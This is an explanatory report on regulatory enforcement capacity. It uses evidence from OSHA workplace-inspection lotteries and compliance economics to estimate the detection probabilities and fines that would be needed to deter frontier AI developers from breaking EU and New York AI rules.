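# How much enforcement capacity an AI oversight body needs to change developer behavior

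## What enforcement capacity is and how its effects are measured

Enforcement capacity is the staff, skills, money, legal powers and access to information that let a regulator detect violations and impose consequences. Few regulators can check every firm they oversee, so it matters how much a given amount of capacity changes firms' behavior. Governments now face this question for artificial intelligence, where new laws bind frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. For decades, economists have studied the effects of enforcement in workplace safety, pollution control and tax, and nearly all the usable evidence comes from those fields.

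### One case from rule to penalty

A 2016 fact sheet from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) describes how the agency handles a case. Suppose a metal-parts plant with sixty workers runs a press without the guard that a federal standard requires.

The agency needs information before it can act. From 1996 to 2011, OSHA surveyed between 60,000 and 80,000 workplaces a year in hazardous industries and asked for their injury figures, according to Johnson, Levine and Toffel's *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023). Even so, it aimed to reach each eligible workplace only once every three years. Workers' complaints are another source. For less serious complaints, OSHA may telephone the employer, who has five working days to reply in writing. If the reply is adequate and satisfies the complainant, an inspector generally does not visit.

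OSHA used the survey to draw up two inspection lists, a primary one of the roughly 3,500 workplaces with the highest injury rates and a secondary one of about 7,000 more. Choosing whom to inspect by predicted risk, instead of at random or in rotation, is called targeting. If an area office could not cover its whole list, it entered the number of visits it could manage, and software randomly picked that many workplaces. According to Labor Department figures cited in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety* (Li and Singleton, 2017), inspectors reached only 16 percent of the workplaces on the two lists between August 2010 and September 2011, even though these were among the most dangerous workplaces the agency knew of.

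An inspector who reaches the plant must notice the missing guard, recognize it as a violation and collect evidence that will survive a challenge. This depends more on skill and time than on the number of inspectors. In a large and complicated firm, it can take years. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026), a survey of misinformation laws, reports that almost two years passed between the opening of proceedings against the social network X and the first non-compliance decision under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The survey concludes more broadly that a regulator's formal powers are a poor guide to its capacity.

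After finding a violation, OSHA issues a citation that names the broken rule and sets a deadline for repair. It must issue the citation within six months of the violation. Confirming the repair may take another visit, and follow-up visits rank last among the agency's six priorities.

A citation usually carries a penalty, which OSHA may reduce for small employers and for those who act in good faith. The average federal penalty for a serious violation was $4,678 in fiscal year 2025, according to the union federation AFL-CIO, as reported in EHS Today's *Workplace Death, Injury Rates Still Too High*. Penalty credibility is the extent to which firms believe that a penalty allowed by law will be imposed, upheld and collected. Escalation is a rule or practice of responding to repeat or unresolved violations with more inspections and larger penalties. OSHA's separate categories for repeated and uncorrected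 violations give it a basis for escalation.

Finally, the plant has 15 working days to contest the citation. If it does, the case goes to an independent commission, OSHRC. Many disputes need not reach the commission, because the employer can first meet the area director and settle. Contested cases take inspectors' and lawyers' time, which gives a thinly staffed agency a reason to settle for less.

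A regulator can visit firms occasionally or supervise them permanently. Under permanent supervision, which is common for large banks, a named team follows one firm all year. A regulator may also rely on a third-party auditor, a private body paid by the firm or someone else to check the firm's compliance.

### Inspectors, inspections and detection

Public argument about enforcement tends to slide between three quantities: the number of inspectors, the rate of inspection and the detection probability.

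The number of inspectors is an input to enforcement. Agencies often count inspectors in full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is one person working a full year, so someone hired at midyear adds half an FTE. OSHA had 846 inspectors in February 2024 and 736 in June 2025, according to the Labor Department's internal watchdog, cited in Bloomberg Law's *Worker Safety Agency Lost Scores of Inspectors Under Trump 2.0* (2026). The AFL-CIO reports 618 federal inspectors for fiscal year 2025, but it may count them differently from the watchdog.

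The rate of inspection is the share of firms that receive a visit in a given period. It depends on the number of staff, how long each visit takes and what other work inspectors have to do. The watchdog's figures work out to a 13 percent fall in staff. *Workplace Inspections by OSHA Dropped Over a Six-Month Period of 2025* (2026), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, cites Labor Department data showing that inspections fell by 20 percent over six months of 2025 compared with the same months of 2024. The staffing and inspection figures cover slightly different periods, so the gap between them proves little, but the two do not necessarily fall at the same rate. The AFL-CIO complains that the agency has told inspectors to spend more time on outreach to employers, which would lower the rate of inspection at any level of staffing.

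The detection probability is the chance that a given violation is found and proved, and it is lower than the chance of an inspection. The AFL-CIO estimates that federal OSHA has enough inspectors to visit each workplace once every 191 years, or about 0.5 percent of workplaces a year. If we assume, for illustration, that an inspector on site has an even chance of finding and proving a particular violation, the yearly detection probability is about 0.26 percent, or once in about 380 years. These are averages, and targeting is meant to make inspections more likely at dangerous workplaces. A plant on OSHA's list of such workplaces faced a far higher chance of a visit than a bookshop did.

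On the standard account, a violation is worth avoiding when the expected penalty is high enough. The expected penalty is the probability of detection multiplied by what the firm would lose if caught. Enforcement can change firms' behavior through specific or general deterrence. Specific deterrence is the change in a firm's behavior after it has itself been inspected or penalized, as when the metal-parts plant fits a guard after its citation. General deterrence is the change in the behavior of firms that were not inspected but know that others were, or that they might be, as when a competitor hears about the fine and fits a guard too. An agency that can visit only one workplace in two hundred a year depends heavily on general deterrence.

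Both depend on what firms believe about the regulator, and those beliefs can become inaccurate. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which a firm does not know whether an inspector can carry out audits at all. Each time an expected audit does not happen, the firm becomes more inclined to think that the inspector cannot act, even though the inspector's capacity has not changed. Making the inspector more willing to audit does not necessarily restore deterrence in that situation.

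### Why inspected firms look worse

Comparing inspected firms with uninspected ones gives the wrong answer about whether inspections work, because regulators do not choose firms at random. Li and Singleton report that 19,293 of the 35,820 inspections federal OSHA carried out in fiscal year 2015 were responses to accidents, complaints, referrals and the like, and that 912 of those followed a fatal or catastrophic accident. Correlating inspections with deaths in such data would therefore make inspections appear to cause deaths.

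Statistical adjustment only partly helps. A researcher can compare plants of the same size, industry and past injury rate, but cannot see whether the foreman is careless or the machinery is about to fail, and a complaint to OSHA may reflect either. *A Low-Cost RCT of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* (2014), the plan for a large study of OSHA, attributes the widely varying results of earlier research to this problem.

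Following the same firm over time introduces a different error. Injury rates fluctuate, and a plant inspected after an unusually bad year will probably have a better one next year whatever the inspector does. Li and Singleton suspect that this explains a 1981 finding by Cooke and Gautschi, who credited citations with a 23 percent fall in days lost to injury at plants with more than 200 workers. The choice of bad firms makes inspections look useless, while the rebound from bad years makes them look better than they are, so a reader cannot correct for both by adjusting every result in the same direction.

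Counting violations can also mislead, because more inspection uncovers more of them. Suppose firms commit 1,000 violations a year and the regulator detects 5 percent, so it records 50. The regulator then hires enough staff to detect 10 percent, and firms respond by cutting their violations to 700. The regulator now records 70 violations, 40 percent more than before, even though actual violations have fallen by 30 percent.

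### Lotteries, cutoffs and natural experiments

To measure the effect of inspections, researchers need a comparison group of firms that went uninspected for reasons unrelated to their safety. Random assignment provides one. When a lottery decides which plants on a list are inspected, the two groups start out about equally safe on average, so any later difference in injuries beyond what chance would produce comes from the inspections. OSHA used a lottery because its area offices had too few inspectors for their lists, and this shortage made it possible to measure the effects of enforcement capacity. California's state agency also inspected some workplaces at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that had been eligible but not chosen. In testimony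 to a US House committee, Levine (2012) likened the method to the analysis of a clinical trial.

Researchers can use the same lottery to measure general deterrence by looking at workplaces other than the one inspected. In *Organizational and Geographic Spillover Effects of Regulatory Inspections*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2017) tested whether an inspection lowered injury rates at other workplaces in the same area and industry. They estimated small declines, none of them statistically significant.

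When inspections are not assigned at random, researchers can estimate their effects by comparing firms just above and just below a cutoff. In one round of OSHA's program, a plant went on the primary list if it reported more than 15 cases per 100 full-time equivalent workers that led to days away from work, restricted duties or a transfer. A second measure could also put a plant on the list. Plants at 14.9 and 15.1 are much alike, but Li and Singleton found that crossing the cutoff raised the chance of an inspection under the program by 22.7 percentage points. Plants could not easily aim to stay below the cutoff, because they reported their figures before OSHA set it. The results apply only to firms near the cutoff, and the method needs data on a great many of them. When Li and Singleton used data from 2007 alone, their estimate fell to a small and statistically insignificant level.

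A natural experiment is an event outside firms' control that changes enforcement for some firms but not others, which lets researchers compare the two groups. If a budget cut closed one regional office but not another, for example, researchers could test whether injuries rose more in the region that lost its office. The comparison is valid only if injuries would have followed the same trend in both regions without the closure. No one can check this directly, but similar trends before the closure make it more believable.

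Good research designs are rare even in this well-studied field. When the U.S. Department of Labor graded studies of OSHA enforcement on the strength of their causal evidence, it rated none high and five moderate, including the California study.

### Being chosen and being inspected

Inspectors do not get to every workplace the lottery picks, so the effect of being picked differs from the effect of being inspected. The two are often confused in published figures.

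In a hypothetical group of 2,000 identical factories, each would have 10 injuries a year without inspection, and an inspection prevents one of them. A lottery chooses 1,000 factories, and inspectors visit 800 of those. The chosen factories then average 9.2 injuries (800 have 9 and 200 have 10), and the others average 10. The difference of 0.8 injuries, or 8 percent, is the intention-to-treat effect, which is the effect of being chosen, whether or not an inspector came. Dividing 0.8 injuries by the 80 percent of chosen factories that were inspected gives 1 injury, or 10 percent, which is the effect on the inspected factories.

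In real data, skipping the division and comparing the 800 visited factories with the 200 that inspectors missed would bring back the selection problem. The missed factories may be remote, uncooperative or about to close.

Now suppose that inspectors also visit 300 of the unchosen factories because of complaints. That group's average falls to 9.7, and the gap between the groups shrinks to 0.5. The remedy is to divide by the difference in inspection rates:

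effect of an inspection = (9.7 − 9.2) / (0.8 − 0.3) = 1 injury prevented

Li and Singleton do the same division at their cutoff and estimate that each inspection reduces serious cases by 1.79 per 100 full-time equivalent workers, or 20 percent.

The federal lottery provides estimates of both effects. Arnold Ventures, which supported the research, reports that being chosen cut injuries involving days away from work by 3 percent over four years. Inspectors reached about 80 percent of the chosen workplaces, so the estimated effect on inspected workplaces is a 4 percent reduction. Neither estimate quite reached statistical significance. The 4 percent figure is also probably too low, because it doesn't account for inspections within the next three years at 24 percent of the workplaces that were not chosen.

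Assessing capacity requires both numbers. The effect on the inspected measures what one visit achieves, while the intention-to-treat effect measures what the program achieves with the staff it actually has, including the visits it misses. An agency with excellent inspectors can still have a negligible overall effect if it has too few of them to make most of its planned visits.

### Changed behavior and regulatory activity

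Injuries, emissions and tax paid are outcomes, which measure what firms did, while visits, citations and fines measure what the regulator did. The 20 percent fall in OSHA inspections does not by itself show whether anyone was injured as a result. The number of recorded violations depends on the actions of both firms and the regulator, so it matters that *The effectiveness of environmental monitoring and enforcement* (Gray and Shimshack, 2011), a review of the research on pollution, found significant reductions in emissions as well as in violations.

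Outcome measures have a weakness too, because firms often report the outcomes themselves. The AFL-CIO estimates that US private industry has 5.0 to 7.5 million work-related injuries and illnesses a year, while employers reported nearly 3.1 million. A steady undercount would do little harm to a comparison between two groups, but Johnson and colleagues explain that inspections may change the reporting itself. An employer cited for sloppy records may start to log every injury, which would hide a real improvement. Fear of another inspection may lead an employer to log fewer injuries, so that safety appears to improve when it hasn't. Johnson and colleagues therefore rely mainly on injuries that keep people off work, which are harder to leave out. Li and Singleton looked for signs of concealment in later inspections, and their results are somewhat reassuring. They found record-keeping citations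 at 0.32 percent of workplaces above the cutoff and 0.35 percent of those below it.

### Why AI has to borrow its evidence

Nobody has yet measured the causal effect of enforcement on AI developers, mainly because there has been so little enforcement. The European Commission gained the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers only on 2 August 2026, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *Null Compliance* (2024) calls New York City's rule on hiring algorithms the first law to require published bias audits of commercial products. That rule dates only from July 2023 and binds employers and city agencies, not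 the companies that train the models.

Time alone will not solve this measurement problem. The heaviest duties in the EU's AI Act fall on providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the Act's legal category for the most capable models. There are few such companies, and the powers over all of them took effect on the same day, so there is no random assignment and no obvious comparison group. A before-and-after comparison would also mislead, because firms start to change before the powers take effect. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of empirical research, finds that anticipating regulation can be enough to change what organizations do.

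The early data are descriptive. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, searched Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI models, up to a month after the fining power began. They found just over 1,500 records that mention the Act among more than four million documentation pages, one million discussions and 73 million logged changes. Most of the compliance statements dealt with who was responsible, and few explained how anyone had complied. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the evidence on whether AI risk management works in practice as limited. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), a study of algorithmic fairness programs at lenders, argues that proposals for regulation too rarely draw on evidence about which interventions work. For now, that evidence has to come from studies of factories, polluters and taxpayers,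 and from studies of banks when the question concerns a few very large firms.

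## Detection, penalties and the decision to comply

Results from factories and power plants apply to AI developers only if both kinds of firms comply for similar reasons. The standard economic account of those reasons, set out in *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968), assumes that people break a rule when they expect to gain more by breaking it than by using the same time and money in some other way. On this view, a penalty is a possible loss, and offenders have the same basic motives as other people but differ in what they stand to gain or lose.

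### The compliance condition

Take a firm that cares only about money and is indifferent to risk, so that a one-in-ten chance of losing $1 million weighs the same as a certain loss of $100,000. By violating a rule it gains G, which is usually the cost it saves by not complying. With probability p, a regulator finds and proves the violation, and the firm pays F. On average, the violation is worth

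(1 − p) × G + p × (G − F) = G − pF

The firm complies when G < pF. Heyes (1998) gives the same condition for polluters, which install the required equipment if it costs no more than the expected penalty.

This condition is hard to meet when inspections are rare. Stansbury (2021), in *Do US Firms Have an Incentive to Comply with the FLSA and the NLRA*, applied it to US labor law and found that some firms' chance of a federal inspection may be as low as 2 percent a year, even in sectors where violations are likely. At that rate, the penalty would have to be more than fifty times the gain, even if every inspection uncovered the violation.

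A real firm would count several other things. Exposure may cost it customers, staff or investors, a reputational loss that we can call L. The fine may arrive years after the gain, and money due later weighs less. And a firm cannot pay more than it has. If W is the most it can pay, T the delay in years and r the yearly rate at which it discounts future money, the firm complies when

G < p × [L + min(F, W) / (1 + r)^T]

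At an annual discount rate of 15 percent, a fine paid after four years has a present value of 57 percent of its face value. This discount does not apply to the reputational loss if the news breaks early.

Enforcement mistakes also weaken deterrence, including penalties for firms that complied. In their survey of the economic theory, *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, Polinsky and Shavell (2005) show that wrongful penalties reduce the advantage of complying. If a regulator penalizes 10 percent of violators and 3 percent of compliant firms, complying lowers a firm's risk of a penalty by only 7 percentage points.

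Firms also differ in what compliance costs them. *Implementing Environmental Regulation* (Heyes 2000) sets out a basic model in which a firm complies if doing so costs less than the expected penalty. Extra inspectors raise that penalty, so they change the behavior only of firms whose costs are just above it. There are usually some such firms among thousands of factories, but there may be none among a handful of frontier developers. In that case, a regulator could add staff for some time without any effect and then see an abrupt change in compliance.

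### Few inspectors and very large fines

A 10 percent chance of a $1 million fine and a 1 percent chance of a $10 million fine have the same expected value. The second costs the public less, because detection requires inspectors, lawyers and judges, while a fine only moves money from the firm to the treasury. Becker reasoned that if offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is to push the probability of conviction close to zero and raise the fine to compensate. On this reasoning, a legislature could make up for a shortage of inspectors by raising the statutory fine.

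Becker did not recommend near-zero detection in all circumstances. Raising the probability of punishment deters people who like risk more than raising the punishment by the same percentage does, and the reverse is true for people who dislike risk. Judges had long believed that the certainty of punishment mattered more than its severity, and early statistics on seven serious crimes supported this. Becker inferred that offenders, on balance, like risk, in which case near-zero detection is not the best policy.

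Firms' limited assets are the most obvious practical obstacle. If a company can pay at most $200 million and the detection probability is 1 percent, its expected fine cannot exceed $2 million, whatever the statute allows. Heyes reports evidence that large US corporations have lowered this limit further by moving their most hazardous operations into subsidiaries with few assets.

Limited assets matter most for rare disasters. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a substandard chemical tank with a 10 percent chance of rupturing and causing $10 million of harm. If detection were certain, the state could deter its use equally well with a $10 million fine after a spill or a $1 million fine for using the tank at all. The owner may be able to pay only the smaller fine, but imposing it requires inspecting tanks that have not leaked. Similarly, fining a developer for skipping a required safety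 test on a model that has so far done no harm requires checking whether the test was done.

Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, objected that very large penalties for everything remove the reason to stop at a small offense. A thief who will lose a hand for taking $5 may as well take $5,000. Economists call the incentive to choose the lesser offense marginal deterrence. If the fine for filing a safety report late were as ruinous as the fine for concealing a dangerous test result, a developer that had missed the deadline would have nothing more to lose by concealing the result.

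Polinsky and Shavell add that one inspector often looks for many kinds of violation at once. An agency with enough staff to catch the gravest violations will also catch minor ones, so minor ones do not need the maximum fine. Polinsky and Shavell also show that rare, enormous fines burden people who dislike risk, including those who obey the law if the authorities sometimes make mistakes.

Finally, firms can contest fines or hide violations. A lawyer who can reduce a fine by a fifth saves the client $200,000 on a $1 million fine and $300 million on a $1.5 billion one, so larger fines justify much larger legal budgets. Heyes reviews models in which this effect is strong enough that raising the fine increases illegal dumping. In another model, firms spend money to hide violations. More frequent inspections in that model encourage this spending, while more thorough ones discourage it, which is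 an argument for using extra staff to inspect each firm more thoroughly. These effects are theoretical and depend on how easily firms can hide violations or litigate, but both seem realistic for a large technology company.

Polinsky and Shavell believe that many existing fines are too low and that governments could often double them and spend less on enforcement. They cite an estimate that monetary sanctions on corporations averaged 33 percent of the harm caused, though the estimate excludes restitution, civil penalties and private lawsuits.

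### Why firms comply more than the fines predict

According to *Regulatory Dealing*, a theoretical paper about the US Environmental Protection Agency, the agency rarely pursues the violations it observes, and the violators it does pursue face an expected penalty that is small compared with the cost of complying. Yet firms comply much of the time. This is called the Harrington paradox, after Winston Harrington, who proposed a solution in 1988.

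Gray and Shadbegian (2005) summarize the solution as dividing firms into two classes. The regulator rarely inspects cooperative firms and enforces heavily against the rest, so firms want to be in the first class. In a simplified example with invented numbers, complying costs a plant $100,000 a year. A plant in good standing has a 10 percent chance of being inspected each year. If the inspector finds a violation, the plant isn't fined but goes on a watch list. Plants on the list have a 50 percent chance of inspection each year and face a $150,000 fine for a violation. They get off the list only when an inspector finds them in compliance.

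The expected fine never exceeds $75,000 a year, which is less than the $100,000 a year it costs to comply, so a plant that looked only one year ahead would never comply. But a plant that always violates ends up on the list permanently and pays an average of $75,000 a year. If it complies while on the list, it spends about two years there, followed by about ten years in good standing, when it can violate for free. Its costs then average less than $17,000 a year. Escalation therefore leads the plant to comply in about one year out of six.

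Tests partly support the idea. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, moved laboratory participants between two such groups and found that compliance changed less sharply than the model predicts. They could explain the difference by assuming that people calculate imperfectly. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, showed that Harrington's results need not hold when firms differ and the regulator, like regulators of AI, does not know their compliance costs.

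There are several competing explanations. *Regulatory Dealing* proposes a bargain in which the agency tolerates violations in some contexts to obtain more compliance in others, so its apparent leniency may be deliberate. Shimshack and Ward point out that plants cannot fully control their discharges, and conclude that ordinary economic incentives explain at least some compliance beyond what the law requires. A plant may aim well below the limit so that an unexpectedly high discharge does not exceed it. Gray and Shadbegian note that researchers outside economics put more weight on social norms and corporate culture.

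Part of the paradox may also come from poor measurement. Heyes warns that agencies usually label a source "compliant" by default if they have not shown it to be in violation. In 1979 the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government, estimated that only 3 percent of the sources classed as fully compliant with air pollution limits really were. However, an early White House study found 65 percent of industrial sources in violation, but only 11 percent of the time, which suggests that many violations were brief.

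Escalation and bargaining both require a regulator to return to the same firm and carry out its threats, which should be easier for a small staff with a few developers to oversee than with thousands of plants. Norms might sustain compliance for a while with little enforcement. But *Building Better Compliance*, a law review article, predicts much more resistance where violations are hard to detect and the rules are especially costly to follow. Many duties on AI developers may fit that description, so it would be risky to plan a regulator on the assumption that the paradox will recur.

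### The arithmetic for an AI developer

Suppose a frontier developer has revenue of $50 billion a year, or about $4.2 billion a month. If it cuts short a required evaluation, it can release a model sooner and bring in an extra 2 percent of one month's revenue, about $83 million. Suppose also, for simplicity, that all of this is profit.

New York's law on frontier developers, which takes effect in January 2027, caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million. The developer earns that much in under eleven minutes. Even if the state were certain to detect the violation, the shortcut would still yield $82 million after the fine.

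The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover for providers of general-purpose models, which here would be $1.5 billion. A fine of that size deters the shortcut once p exceeds about 5.6 percent ($83 million divided by $1.5 billion). If the shortcut is worth 10 percent of a month's revenue, about $417 million, p must exceed about 28 percent. These thresholds are the same for a developer of any size because both the gain and the cap are shares of revenue, whereas a flat cap deters a developer less as it grows.

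The EU cap is based on turnover in the preceding financial year. If the developer's revenue has doubled since then, the cap is $750 million and both thresholds double. This lag matters most when the penalty soon follows the violation. If the Commission uses the year before its decision rather than the year before the violation, a long case against a growing firm would raise the cap.

The maximum fine also differs from the fine a firm should expect. The table shows the detection probability above which the developer complies if the fine is the only penalty.

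| Fine if caught | Gain of $83 million | Gain of $417 million |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million (New York cap, first violation) | Never complies | Never complies |
| $1.5 billion (EU cap, steady revenue) | 5.6% | 28% |
| $750 million (EU cap, revenue has doubled) | 11% | 56% |
| $375 million (a quarter of the $1.5 billion cap) | 22% | Never complies |
| $150 million (a tenth of the $1.5 billion cap) | 56% | Never complies |

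Where the cap is as low as New York's, the fine won't deter developers no matter how many inspectors there are, but inspectors could still deter violations by publicizing them. If exposure would cost the developer 1 percent of its annual revenue, or $500 million, the smaller shortcut stops being profitable once p exceeds about 17 percent. Almost all of that deterrence comes from the reputational loss, so it depends on whether customers and investors care about the violation.

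Where the maximum penalty is high and the regulator is willing to use most of it, the main limit on deterrence is the probability of detection. To reach a 30 percent probability, an agency would have to notice six in ten violations and prove half of those cases. Both steps take skilled staff. Polinsky and Shavell assume that each additional dollar spent on enforcement raises the detection probability by less than the one before. If that holds for AI, going from almost no enforcement capacity to a modest amount would improve detection the most per dollar.

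### Formal models of AI compliance

Recent models of AI regulation partly support this arithmetic. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) model compliance with India's data protection law. A firm complies when k < ρ(F + L), where k is the yearly cost of complying, ρ is the probability that a breach occurs and the authorities detect and punish it, F is the fine and L is the reputational loss. With k at 100 million rupees, F at the legal maximum of 2.5 billion and L at 1 billion, the firm complies whenever ρ exceeds about 2.9 percent. They conclude that compliance is limited by the regulator's ability to detect violations, since the fines are already large. The figures are illustrative, and ρ also includes the chance that a breach happens at all, which the regulator does not control.

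Darapaneni and colleagues model an auditor who checks 8 of a firm's 20 controls and has an 80 percent chance of spotting a defect in any control checked. The chance of catching a given defect is 0.8 × 8/20, or 32 percent per audit, and about 69 percent over three yearly audits. They recommend better detection or better targeting over more auditors. The formula alone does not support that preference, because perfect detection would raise the chance per audit to only 40 percent, while checking all 20 controls would raise it to 80 percent. Their case depends on the claim that automated checks cost almost nothing.

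*Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) treats compliance as a matter of degree. It studies companies that must remove people's data from trained AI models when asked. More thorough removal makes the model less accurate, and the company chooses how thorough to be. An auditor then tests the model and is more likely to detect a problem when removal is less thorough. In the paper's formula, an auditor who runs five tests has a 63 percent chance of catching a company that leaves a certain amount of the data's influence in place, and a 95 percent chance if the company leaves three times as much.

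In this model, larger fines improve compliance by less and less, which the paper calls the "penalty saturation effect." Each further step toward full removal reduces accuracy by more than the last, so the company needs a larger threat to take it. In simulations, compliance improved sharply until the fine was about twice the cost of one test, then leveled off. More inspections have diminishing returns for the same reason, so a regulator whose fines have reached this limit cannot assume that extra staff will achieve much more. Where the limit lies for a frontier developer is unknown, because it depends on how steeply the cost of compliance rises, and Lin and colleagues calibrated the model on a 7,850-parameter classifier of handwritten digits.

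They also find that an auditor does better by announcing in advance how intensively it will inspect, when its goals include revenue from fines net of inspection costs. An auditor that cares enough about this revenue will announce fewer inspections and accept weaker compliance, so the finding is a poor guide for an agency concerned mainly with safety.

In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model one company that develops a general-purpose system and others that adapt it for particular uses. A weak safety standard that applies only to the adapters can make the final products less safe, because the developer cuts its spending on safety and relies on the adapters to meet the minimum. Suitable standards for both the developer and the adapters can improve safety and leave all of them better off. They assume that every company meets the standards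 that apply to it, so the model doesn't include enforcement capacity. In practice, a regulator might have rules for both groups but be able to check only the adapters, whose products are easier to examine. The developer would then have the same incentive to cut safety spending as if no standard applied to it.

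## What an inspection does to the firm inspected

In theory, a firm should become more careful after an inspection. The best data on how much more careful it becomes, and for how long, come from workplace safety inspections assigned by lottery.

### Injuries after an inspection

The California study by Levine and colleagues covers random inspections in dangerous industries from 1996 to 2006. At the 409 inspected firms, injuries fell by 9.4 percent relative to the 409 controls, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 percent. The 95 percent confidence intervals are 2 to 18 percent for injuries and 8 to 51 percent for costs, so the true effects could be small or large. Costs might fall more than injuries if inspections mainly prevent serious injuries, but with intervals this wide, the difference could be due to chance. The declines lasted at least five years, the longest period the study examined.

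The injury figures come from workers' compensation claims, which avoids the problem of inspections changing what employers log. That problem can be large. Levine and colleagues point out that reported injury rates at very large manufacturing plants more than doubled after OSHA imposed multimillion-dollar fines on a few large plants for poor record-keeping in the late 1980s.

Inspections did no visible harm to the businesses. By 2006, 4.4 percent of the inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6 percent of the controls. Employment was 2.7 percent higher at inspected firms, with an interval from −0.5 to 5.8 percent, which makes large job losses unlikely. The evidence on sales is much weaker, with an interval from −8.4 to 8.8 percent, so a 5 percent loss could have gone unnoticed.

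The control group is the study's main weakness. Levine and colleagues did not have the list of firms the agency used for its lottery, so they built the control group by matching firms on industry, region and size. It may include some firms that the lottery picked but inspectors skipped. That is why the Labor Department rated the study "moderate", although injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections.

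Researchers studying OSHA's federal Site-Specific Targeting program could use its lottery to measure the effect of inspections. Their sample covered 13,251 workplaces from 2001 to 2010, mostly factories, warehouses and nursing homes, with injury rates two to four times the national average. Being chosen cut injuries involving days away from work by 3 percent, and being inspected cut them by 4 percent, or 0.8 injuries per inspection. The p-value was 0.07, meaning that if inspections did nothing, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 7 percent of the time. Researchers conventionally require less than 5 percent. Arnold Ventures calls the result "highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence." The study found no significant effect on sales, employment or survival.

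Two other studies of the same program report larger effects. Johnson and colleagues estimate that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a 9 percent reduction. Li and Singleton found a 20 percent reduction at the cutoff in cases leading to days away from work, restricted duties or a transfer in the first calendar year after the inspection cycle.

### Why the estimates differ

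The 4 percent and 9 percent estimates both come from the federal lottery. They start from a similar number of injuries: 0.8 is 4 percent of 20 injuries over four years, and 2.4 is 9 percent of about 27 over five, which in both cases is roughly five a year. Part of the gap comes from the control workplaces that OSHA inspected later. Dividing the 3 percent effect of being chosen by the difference in inspection rates, as in the earlier factory example, gives a rough correction:

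3% / (0.80 − 0.24) = 5.4%

This is still well short of 9 percent. The correction is crude, because inspections of the controls generally came in later years and so had less time to prevent injuries. The 9 percent estimate probably reflects a fuller adjustment as well as the longer period. An advantage of the 4 percent estimate is that the researchers registered their method before running the analysis. A cautious reader could take 4 to 9 percent as the plausible range.

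The 20 percent estimate covers a broader set of injuries, including those that left people at work but on lighter duties or in another job. Li and Singleton found no significant effect on injuries that kept people away from work, which was the outcome measured in the federal lottery, or on all recorded injuries together. They suggest that inspections may have made some injuries milder, so that a worker who would have needed lighter duties needed only medical treatment. They also failed to match some workplaces to their inspection records, which could have inflated the estimate. Correcting for this would shrink it by up to 17 percent.

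The workplaces differ too. The California firms had an average of 34 employees, while OSHA's survey generally excluded workplaces with fewer than 40. A small firm without a safety manager may learn more from an inspector than a large plant does. Industry could also matter. The cutoff study estimated a reduction of about 1 case per 100 workers in manufacturing and found no sign of improvement in health services, though neither result was statistically significant.

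But much of the disagreement may be noise. The federal lottery's estimate of 4 percent, with a p-value of 0.07, implies a confidence interval from about zero to 8 percent. The California interval is 2 to 18 percent, and the one at the federal cutoff is about 2 to 42 percent. A true reduction between 3 and 8 percent is compatible with all three. Even with 13,251 workplaces, the federal lottery was barely large enough to distinguish a 4 percent effect from zero, so nobody will be able to measure an effect of that size among a handful of AI developers.

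### The cost of an avoided injury

An inspection under the federal program cost OSHA about $3,400, according to Arnold Ventures. Dividing by the number of injuries avoided gives the agency's cost per injury:

$3,400 / 0.8 = $4,250

With the higher estimate of 2.4 injuries, the cost per avoided injury falls to about $1,400. If the benefit lasts only one year, the cutoff study implies a cost of about $1,900 per avoided case at a plant with 100 full-time workers and $4,700 at one with 40. These figures are as uncertain as the effect estimates behind them. The $4,250 figure has no firm upper limit because the interval around the 0.8 estimate just includes zero.

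These figures also depend on what counts as the cost of an inspection. Li and Singleton divide OSHA's entire federal enforcement budget for 2016, $208 million, by its 31,948 inspections and get $6,500. This average includes overheads and many kinds of inspection, and using it would nearly double every figure above. It is the better guide for planning a new agency, which has to pay for offices, managers and lawyers as well as inspectors' time.

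None of this includes what employers spend on repairs. Li and Singleton value an avoided injury at $20,000 to $70,000. They calculate that inspecting a plant with 40 workers would be worthwhile unless compliance cost the employer more than about $7,800 at the low value or $43,700 at the high one. They do not count fines, which averaged about $6,200 per inspection, as a cost to society.

The California data suggest that employers recover some of their spending. Workers' compensation cost the firms in the sample an average of about $25,000 a year. A 26 percent reduction in that cost saves about $33,000 over five years. If the cost fell by only 9.4 percent, as the number of injuries did, the saving would be about $12,000. Levine and colleagues also give a figure of $98,000 to $197,000, but it relies on a survey in which executives estimated that each dollar of direct injury costs brings two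 to five dollars of indirect costs.

### Visits, forms and letters

A regulator short of staff may want to replace visits with paperwork. *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations* (Telle, 2012) describes how Norway's environmental agency tested this in what the paper calls the first experiment of its kind in environmental enforcement. The agency was responsible for about 2,000 firms that imported goods such as toys and electronics from Asia, which might contain hazardous substances. Before 2007 it had hardly enforced the rules on these goods. It then randomly assigned firms to an on-site audit, a self-audit or no audit. In a self-audit, the firm filled in the form an official would have completed during a visit and mailed it back. The agency audited many of the same firms again a year later.

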